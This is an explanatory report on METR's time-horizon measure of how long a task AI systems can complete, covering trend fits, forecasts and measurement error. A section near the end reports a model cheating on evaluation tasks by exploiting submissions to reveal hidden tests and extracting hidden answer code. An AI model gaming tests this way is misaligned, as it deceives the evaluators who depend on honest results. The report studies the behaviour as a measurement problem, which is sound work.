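# When AI Will Complete Longer Tasks Half the Time: Forecasts, Scenarios and the Lag to Economic Effect

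## What a 50 percent time horizon is and what a forecast must specify

An AI system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled professional two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known illustrations of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a group of about 30 people, founded in 2023 and funded mainly by private philanthropy, that accepts free computing credits but no money from the large AI companies whose models it helps test.

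The points on the chart lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so people extend the line to forecast when it will reach a month or a year of human work. Their forecasts differ widely, partly because they disagree about where AI is going and partly because they use "the time horizon" to mean different quantities.

### How METR builds the measure

Most AI tests quickly become too easy. Once systems ace a test, someone writes a harder one, and the new scores can't be compared with the old, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very easy and very hard tasks on a common scale. METR also chose this measure because, according to its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with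 the skills needed for any single step.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). A middling one is to write a short program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and one of the long ones is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours). METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes its tasks as much longer and more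 open-ended.

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and pays them bonuses for finishing and for speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. Where METR has no usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 29 percent of the 228 tasks as estimated this way.

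Then the AI system attempts the same tasks several times each, with the same instructions. It works through a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands and read the results. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task yields a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the level of human performance.

The last step is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve running from near-certain success on short tasks down to near-certain failure on long ones:

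$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the system completes a task, and $t$ is the time the task takes a human. The regression estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each AI system. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50 percent horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

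An invented example shows the fit at work. Suppose a test has five tasks and an AI system attempts each of them ten times.

| Human time | Successes in ten runs | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 | 99% |
| 16 minutes | 9 | 92% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 64% |
| 256 minutes | 3 | 21% |
| 1,024 minutes | 0 | 4% |

The best-fitting curve has $\beta$ of about 0.94 and crosses 50 percent at about 98 minutes. No task in the set takes 98 minutes. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the results, so a different choice of five tasks would have changed it.

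METR does the same with its full set, but gives each task in a family of $n$ similar ones a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$ so that a large batch of near-identical puzzles cannot dominate. It then plots each system's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit behind each horizon does not use release dates. The exponential growth on the chart therefore comes from the data and is not built into the method.

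### What the number does not mean

The horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, not by how long an AI system can run by itself. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row has done a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could have split the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

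According to METR, succeeding at two-hour tasks "half the time" falls somewhere between being able to do half of them and having an even chance at each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at roughly a third, had mixed results on another third, and failed every time at the rest, where trying again would not help.

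A two-hour horizon also does not cover everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks come from programming and related fields, and they are self-contained, clearly specified and checked by a program. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists features of ordinary work that such tasks leave out, such as goals that change along the way and colleagues who disagree about whether the job was done well. Second Thoughts complains that many readers nevertheless took the 2025 paper as confirmation that AI able to replace most remote workers would arrive within five years.

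The number of human hours a task takes depends on who does it. When METR gave outside contractors a few repairs to its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times predicted. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer with little background in it.

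### Fifty percent and eighty percent

An assistant that fails half the time is of little use for a good deal of work. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims for current AI, calls 50 percent a low bar and objects that a chart built on it does not address reliability at all. METR does publish an 80 percent time horizon alongside the other. It reads this figure off the same curve, at the point where the chance of success is 80 percent, and the formula above gives the relation between the two:

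$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times 2^{-1.386/\beta}$$

(The constant 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4, because an 80 percent chance means odds of four to one.) The system in the five-task example has an 80 percent horizon of 35 minutes, a little over a third of its 50 percent horizon. Real curves are flatter, so the gap is wider. Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50 percent ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent, a factor of more than ten. The two horizons grow at much the same pace, though, and in the 2025 paper the 50 percent horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80 percent horizon every 204.

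That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures come from one curve with two adjustable numbers. One of the paper's main authors points out in a January 2026 note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026) that a system's 80 percent horizon can fall when the system gets better at very hard tasks. The new successes flatten the curve, so it crosses 80 percent at a shorter task length.

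Horizons at higher success rates cannot yet be measured. The same note estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98 percent, and every system would appear to have a 99 percent horizon of zero. This limits what the measure can show about automation because, according to the note, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more.

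### What a forecast has to name

Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon formally. For a given population of tasks, let $p(t)$ be the share of attempts that succeed on tasks that take a human time $t$. The $q$-time horizon is the length at which that share equals $q$, or $p^{-1}(q)$. Computing it requires choosing a population of tasks and a value of $q$, such as 50 percent. A forecast must also specify a target length, because even GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a 50 percent time horizon of about two seconds.

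Three target lengths are in common use: a work-week of 40 hours, a work-month of 167 hours and a work-year of 2,000 hours. These count only working hours, so a work-month is far shorter than a calendar month of about 730 hours. Kwa and colleagues defined it this way to make the comparison fair, since people cannot work around the clock. They chose a month as their own target for two reasons. First, they cite Richard Ngo's 2023 argument that an AI able to outdo most knowledgeable people who have a month for each task would exceed human performance at work such as founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Second, a new employee starts to be useful after roughly a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to pick up the background that short tests leave out.

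The choice of task set can matter more than the choice between a week and a month. According to the January 2026 note, horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In OpenAI's own research work, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35 percent of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The 50 percent horizon on those tasks is therefore a few hours at most, while the best measurement on METR's set had reached about 16 hours by May. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over, so this is not a controlled test, but a forecaster who quotes a horizon from one set while meaning the other will be wrong by several doublings.

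A success rule specifies the required success rate and who or what judges success. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when a program scores it. For very long targets, no existing definition settles whether an AI with a three-year horizon works alone for three years or receives the feedback a manager would give a person on such a project. METR writes in a note that its tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human, "so there is no right answer."

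### From a horizon to a date

Once a forecaster has fixed these things, the arithmetic is short. If the best available horizon doubles at a steady rate, then

$$\text{arrival} = \text{start date} + \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{target length}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the current one. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from OpenAI's o1, a December 2024 model with a horizon of 39 minutes. A work-month is 10,020 minutes, or 257 times as long, which is almost exactly eight doublings. At 218 days each, eight doublings take 4.8 years, so the horizon would reach a work-month in the autumn of 2029. Both inputs are out of date, since horizons have lengthened and recent doublings have been faster, but the same calculation works for any target.

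| Target length | Hours | Doublings from 39 minutes | Years at 218 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week | 40 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Work-month | 167 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Work-year | 2,000 | 11.6 | 6.9 |

A work-year is twelve times as long as a work-month, but with exponential growth the horizon reaches a work-year only about two years after it reaches a work-month. This is why forecasters care much more about the doubling time than about today's horizon. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, the work-month horizon would arrive one doubling, or 0.6 years, later, whereas if the doubling time were twice as long, it would arrive 4.8 years later.

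The formula also gives the delay from choosing a different success rate or kind of work. If the 80 percent horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon, it is 2.3 doublings behind, or 1.4 years at this pace. If horizons in another kind of work are 40 to 100 times shorter but double equally fast, they are 3 to 4 years behind.

All of this assumes a constant doubling time, which cannot last for ever if AI eventually matches people at every task. Kwa and colleagues observe that a system able to do every task human experts can do, with a success rate of at least 50 percent, would have an infinite 50 percent horizon. To reach infinity by a definite date, the horizon would at some point have to grow faster than any exponential. We cannot tell from this argument when that faster growth would begin.

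Some forecasts start instead from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, is broader than METR's set of tasks, but its points do not represent human hours. To get a time horizon from it, a forecaster must first estimate how ECI scores relate to time horizons.

### Three scenarios and a lag

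In the base case, the doubling time stays near its recent value, so the date formula applies unchanged, using a single doubling time throughout.

In the recursive-improvement scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last (superexponential growth). Assuming a constant doubling time would make the forecast date too late, so the forecaster has to add up progressively shorter doubling times.

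In the slow-conversion scenario, measured horizons keep rising, but usable work and economic effect lag behind. Ramez Naam argues for something close to this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reads figures released by OpenAI and Google as showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the test horizons suggest, and that the gap is widening.

The conversion lag is the time between an AI system reaching a horizon on tests and that ability having a stated effect on real work or the economy. The forecaster must also name the effect, because the first company could hand month-long projects to AI years before national output visibly rises.

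## What the benchmark record predicts if the trend holds

The base case needs one doubling time, but METR's record has yielded several: about seven months, a little over four, 3.6, and slightly under three. These estimates come from overlapping data and differ mostly because the fits start in different years. A horizon of one work-week must double 5.6 times to reach a work-year, which takes about three years at the slowest rate and less than a year and a half at the fastest.

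### The record from 2019 to spring 2026

Kwa and colleagues drew their 170 tasks from a set of very short software actions, METR's HCAST collection of longer programming jobs, and RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research. METR reported that how long a task takes a human strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. The best model's horizon had doubled about every seven months since GPT-2.

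The worked example in METR's paper projects a work-month horizon in the autumn of 2029. A summary of the study, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), gives the forecast range as 2027 to 2031. Starting from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024, a date in 2027 requires a doubling every three to four and a half months, and a date in 2031 requires one every nine months or more. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR's original report noted that doublings might already have sped up to every three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this.

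METR revised the measure in January 2026 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST. It also dropped 15 tasks and corrected 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a model could cheat, or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models and fitted the trend over three periods.

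| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The ranges are METR's confidence intervals. The full-period figure for the new version still relies on the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.)

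The new tasks made the recent trend steeper by lowering the estimated horizons of models at its start and raising those at its end. The estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, November 2025) rose by 55 and 11 percent. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. So a change of about a third in the task set shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, without any new information about how fast AI was improving.

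The horizons themselves also became less certain as they grew.

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
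| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Lee, who explains why its upper bound is so high. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that it completes and tasks that it fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Its horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. David Rein of METR calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

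METR's task set had too few long tasks to measure the next record-holder precisely, so METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, described this as the upper edge of the range METR could measure. A lower bound can be evidence against a slow trend, but it can't distinguish a fast trend from a very fast one.

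### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, and that it would have to build much longer ones. Kinniment and colleagues added such tasks in their 20 November update, though they warn in its title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Adding longer tasks restores some model failures at the top of the scale, which the fit had lacked. But human times are harder to measure for these tasks, because timing several skilled people on a job of many weeks is slow and expensive. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. At the task lengths that matter most for a work-month forecast, the curve's horizontal scale therefore depends heavily on judgement about how long a person would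 need.

Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continued on work that a program can score, but that models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the most specific figures in the press and credits them to the technology news site The Information. By these figures, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work-week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

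The work-week figure for Astra is second-hand and round, but it fits the trend in earlier measurements. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, extrapolating to that date from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes gives about 32 hours, and extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives about 45. Forty hours is therefore plausible, though this doesn't confirm it as a measurement of Astra. If the figure's interval were proportionally as wide as that of Opus 4.6, it would run from 17 hours to about 220, a range that includes a work-month of 167 hours.

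Both news accounts also give four months as the doubling time on the original chart, but METR's original figure in March 2025 was seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023 (131 days, or 4.3 months). A reader who takes four months as the original pace would think the trend had barely changed, when the rate has almost doubled.

### Which years to fit

The argument for using all the data is that noise can easily skew a trend fitted to a short period. A fit that starts in 2019 covers several generations of models and more than ten doublings, and the trend held even as companies changed how they built the models. Refitting the line after every impressive release would have produced many bad forecasts.

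A constant doubling time no longer fits the measurements. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. With a doubling every 196 days, the best horizon in February 2026 should have been about two and a half hours. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was 5 hours. Starting from the upper end of GPT-4's interval (6.9 minutes) raises the prediction only to 4 hours 52 minutes. Keeping the 196-day doubling time requires assuming that METR underestimated GPT-4 and overestimated Opus 4.6, both by about as much as the intervals allow.

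METR's forecasters had the same problem. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a staff member recalls that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a best time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May. The staff member's month-old forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

It is harder to tell when the pace changed. The record can be divided into four periods, with the growth in each calculated from its first and last models.

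| Stretch | Growth of the horizon | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 6.7 | 222 |
| GPT-4 to o1 (December 2024) | 3.5 to 39 minutes | 3.5 | 182 |
| o1 to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 39 minutes to 5 h 20 min | 3.0 | 117 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 5 h 20 min to about 40 hours | 2.9 | 97 |

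The doubling time fell from around 200 days in the early years to slightly over 100 in the recent ones. The last column shows a fall at every step, but that pattern is less certain because each figure depends on just two models. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. Using that value gives doubling times of 203 and 222 days for the first two stretches, so there is no speed-up before o1. The difference between the last two stretches would disappear if Opus 4.5 had a true horizon of 6 hours 25 minutes, which is well inside its interval.

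Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found a similar pattern from the original tasks, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first eight months of 2025. He thought there had been reasonable arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, would bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was faster than before, but without the very large jumps that some people had expected.

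Both calculations put most of the change after 2024. This casts doubt on the 89-day figure, which comes from a fit that starts in January 2024, when progress had just stalled. On the original tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes. The fit excludes the first model and includes the second, so it starts at the end of the stall and measures only the faster progress that followed.

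Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to distrust that starting point. Instead of assuming, as METR did, that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people, they estimated the shape of the relation from the data. It is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly more difficult for a model. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger gain.

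The best models crossed this flat region during 2024. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and o1 had 39 minutes less than seven months later. That eightfold rise took little improvement in the models, and it comes right at the start of the 89-day fit. All progress since o1 has been beyond the flat region, yet the horizon has still doubled about every 107 days if the work-week figure for Astra is right. The flat region can therefore help explain why METR got 89 days rather than something nearer 110, but not why doubling has been faster than the seven-month trend.

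The best-supported doubling time for a base case in late 2026 is therefore about 3.6 months. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* gave growth of ten times a year, which works out to practically the same doubling time. The estimate has changed little since then, after ten months of further models and a new set of tasks. Errors in the human times are also unlikely to overturn it. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time shifted by less than 10 percent in every variation.

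The same LessWrong post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of what companies spend on computing. While that share is small, a company can multiply its reinforcement learning without raising its total budget much. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget. The record to November 2026 shows no such slowdown, but the predicted period has more than a year left.

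The seven-month trend is then best treated as a pace that growth might return to. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to a work-month in spring 2027 and a work-year in spring 2028. Doubling every seven months would bring it to those lengths in autumn 2027 and autumn 2029.

### Estimating a horizon that METR has not measured

METR says on its tracker that it may take some time to measure a new model or may skip it. It also cannot reliably measure time horizons longer than its longest tasks. Forecasters fill these gaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

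They take the models that have both an ECI score and a measured horizon, and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the horizon. The slope gives the number of ECI points that go with one doubling. A common working value is 5 points per doubling of the 80 percent horizon:

$$h_{80,\,\text{new}} = h_{80,\,\text{old}} \times 2^{(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})/5}$$

Here $E$ is a model's ECI score, and the old model is one whose horizon METR has measured. Suppose the old model has an 80 percent horizon of one hour and the new one scores 10 points higher. Ten points correspond to two doublings, so the new model's estimated 80 percent horizon is four hours. Converting this to a 50 percent horizon requires assuming a ratio between the two. The ratios of 4 to 6 that Kwa and colleagues found give 16 to 24 hours, while a ratio above ten, like the one in METR's first results for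 Opus 4.5, gives more than 40 hours.

The same rule turns a yearly gain in ECI into a doubling time. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months. The news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives two actual rates. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024, or a doubling every 4.3 months. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, puts the gain since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, or a doubling every 3.7 months.

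The agreement with METR's 3.6 months is reassuring, but it is partly circular because forecasters get the 5-point slope from models whose horizons METR has published. If ECI rose by about 15 points a year while those horizons doubled every four months, the slope must be about 5 points per doubling, and putting 15 points a year back into the formula must give four months. A more independent test is whether newer models, which weren't used to estimate the slope, still fall on the line. Few or no measurements are available for this test at the very long horizons that forecasters most want to estimate.

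The forecast depends as much on the slope as on the ECI trend. If ECI rises 15 points a year, the time horizon doubles every 3.2 months at a slope of 4 points per doubling, and every 4.8 months at a slope of 6. The slope could also change, because a model can gain ECI points on short, hard questions without getting better at long projects. Even a formula that predicted METR's results perfectly would not resolve Naam's objection about real research work.

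A forecaster who uses ECI must also decide which models count. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post on METR's investigation of Anthropic (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), reports that the company's ECI gains have run at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025 if its unreleased models are included. With public models alone, according to the post, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. These readings give very different dates. If the trend is 15 points a year, a single 5-point jump brings every later milestone forward by the same four months. A doubled rate halves the remaining wait, so it takes more time off a work-year forecast than off a work-month one.

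## How errors in the measurement move the date

The wait for a target length is the doubling time, $D$, multiplied by the number of doublings left, $N$. When the true horizon is $k$ times shorter than the measured one, the wait grows by

$$D \times \log_2 k$$

whatever the target. When the true doubling time is longer than the measured one by $d$, the wait grows by $d \times N$, so distant targets slip further than near ones.

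If the horizon is 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a work-month after 2.1 doublings and a work-year after 5.6.

| Error | Delay to a work-month | Delay to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| True horizon is 20 hours | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| True horizon is 4 hours | 12 months | 12 months |
| True doubling time is 4.6 months | 2.1 months | 5.6 months |
| True doubling time is 7 months | 7 months | 19 months |

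Overstating the horizon tenfold causes a larger error in a work-month forecast than mistaking a seven-month doubling time for 3.6 months. For a work-year forecast, the doubling-time mistake causes the larger error.

An error in the newest model's horizon often also distorts the estimated doubling time, because that horizon is the last point on the trend line. If METR's human times are too long by the same proportion at every task length, every model's horizon is overstated by that proportion and the doubling time stays the same. But an error that affects only the strongest models changes both the current horizon and the doubling time.

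### The curve that METR fits

METR found an error of this kind in its own analysis. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR note from March 2026, explains that the logistic regression had included a penalty on steep curves (regularization), which made every model's curve slightly too flat. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks, and a flatter curve falls to 50 percent only at longer task lengths, so the penalty raised their horizons. It tended to lower those of weak models. METR removed the penalty on 3 March, which cut recent 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier ones less. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 20 percent cut delays a forecast by about five weeks. METR's January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

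Even without the penalty, failures on easy tasks can distort the result. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it. METR demonstrated this by changing every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the edited results were strictly better, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

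METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results, some using curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some using curves with no fixed shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. The version that best predicted results on unseen task families gave all models the same slope. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information, and METR's 80 percent horizons depend directly on that slope.

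The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. When METR used only the tasks it had kept private, most models' 50 percent horizons moved by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 hours or 20. Those two values are almost five months apart on the forecast.

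Noise in the human times also inflates the horizons of models near the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too high. METR calculates that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR estimated the effect on horizons by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This correction lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. It made little difference to models released before Opus 4.5.

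The correction applies mainly to the newest models, so it also lengthens the doubling time. The next table extends the line from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024 through each value for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3.3 months | early 2027 | early 2028 |
| 7 h 38 min | 3.9 months | summer 2027 | autumn 2028 |
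| 5 h 20 min | 4.6 months | start of 2028 | spring 2029 |

The largest correction delays the date for work-month tasks by about ten months and for work-year tasks by fifteen, but the doubling time is still far below seven months. METR warns against relying on its noise corrections, because it cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60 percent. It considers the mix of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

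### Whether human time tracks difficulty

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, which is how they found the nearly flat region between 2 and 30 minutes. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that infers each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers. In simplified form, their main model is

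$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\,\theta, \qquad \theta = f(\log_2 t) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the ability of an AI system, $\theta$ is the difficulty of a task, and $t$ is the time the task takes a human. $\varepsilon$ is the part of difficulty that human time does not explain, including any part that similar tasks share. $f$ is a spline, a smooth curve fitted to the data. METR assumes that $f$ is a straight line, which means each doubling of human time adds the same amount to difficulty.

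The model also accounts for the correlation between repeated runs of one system on the same task. If these runs were independent, they would all succeed or all fail for about 60 percent of system-task pairs, but the actual share is 83 percent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

To check the spline, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to about four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted results on the rest. On average, it beat the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which the flat region affects most. For the strongest systems, the fitted curves almost coincide, so the re-analysis hardly changes the current level.

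Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores and laid them over METR's chart. The scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the two statisticians' own corrected horizons did. METR's straight line may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. If so, the line supports a forecast that ability will keep growing steadily, but converting that ability into hours requires knowing $f$, the relation between the two, at the target length. The longest of the 228 tasks takes about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the relation should stay straight beyond that.

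Suppose ability keeps growing at a rate that would double the horizon every 3.6 months if each doubling of task length added the same difficulty. Going from 40 hours to a work-month would then take 7.4 months. If each doubling beyond 40 hours added half as much difficulty, it would take 3.7 months, and if each added twice as much, almost 15. The known flat region spans nearly four doublings of task length. A bend that wide just above 40 hours would cover the whole distance to a work-month, and refitting the existing data would not reveal it.

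### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

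METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50 percent horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is longer than a work-month.

The results differ because very few tasks determine where a strong model's curve falls below 50 percent. When METR excluded runs in which the model cheated, it had no data for several informative long tasks. If those runs count as successes, the model has too few failures to bring the curve down to 50 percent within the task set's range, so the curve crosses 50 percent far beyond the longest tasks. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, which shifts the forecast date by more than 16 months.

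None of the scoring rules gives the number a forecaster needs, because a run with cheating does not show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust, and adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That may well be right, but if the trend is needed to interpret Sol's measurement, the measurement cannot also be used to test the trend.

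Cheating affects the estimated doubling time if its frequency changes from one model generation to the next. If newer models cheat more, counting detected cheating as failure lowers their measured time horizons and makes growth look slower, while undetected cheating makes growth look faster. According to its tracker page, METR searches for suspicious runs both automatically and by hand, and several people then review the ones it flags.

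### Objections to the testers and the tasks

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's data on human completion times are too poor to support its chart. He counts 286 successful human attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks in the 2025 study, about three per task. METR found the engineers who attempted the tasks mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more, bonuses aside. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models could have memorised.

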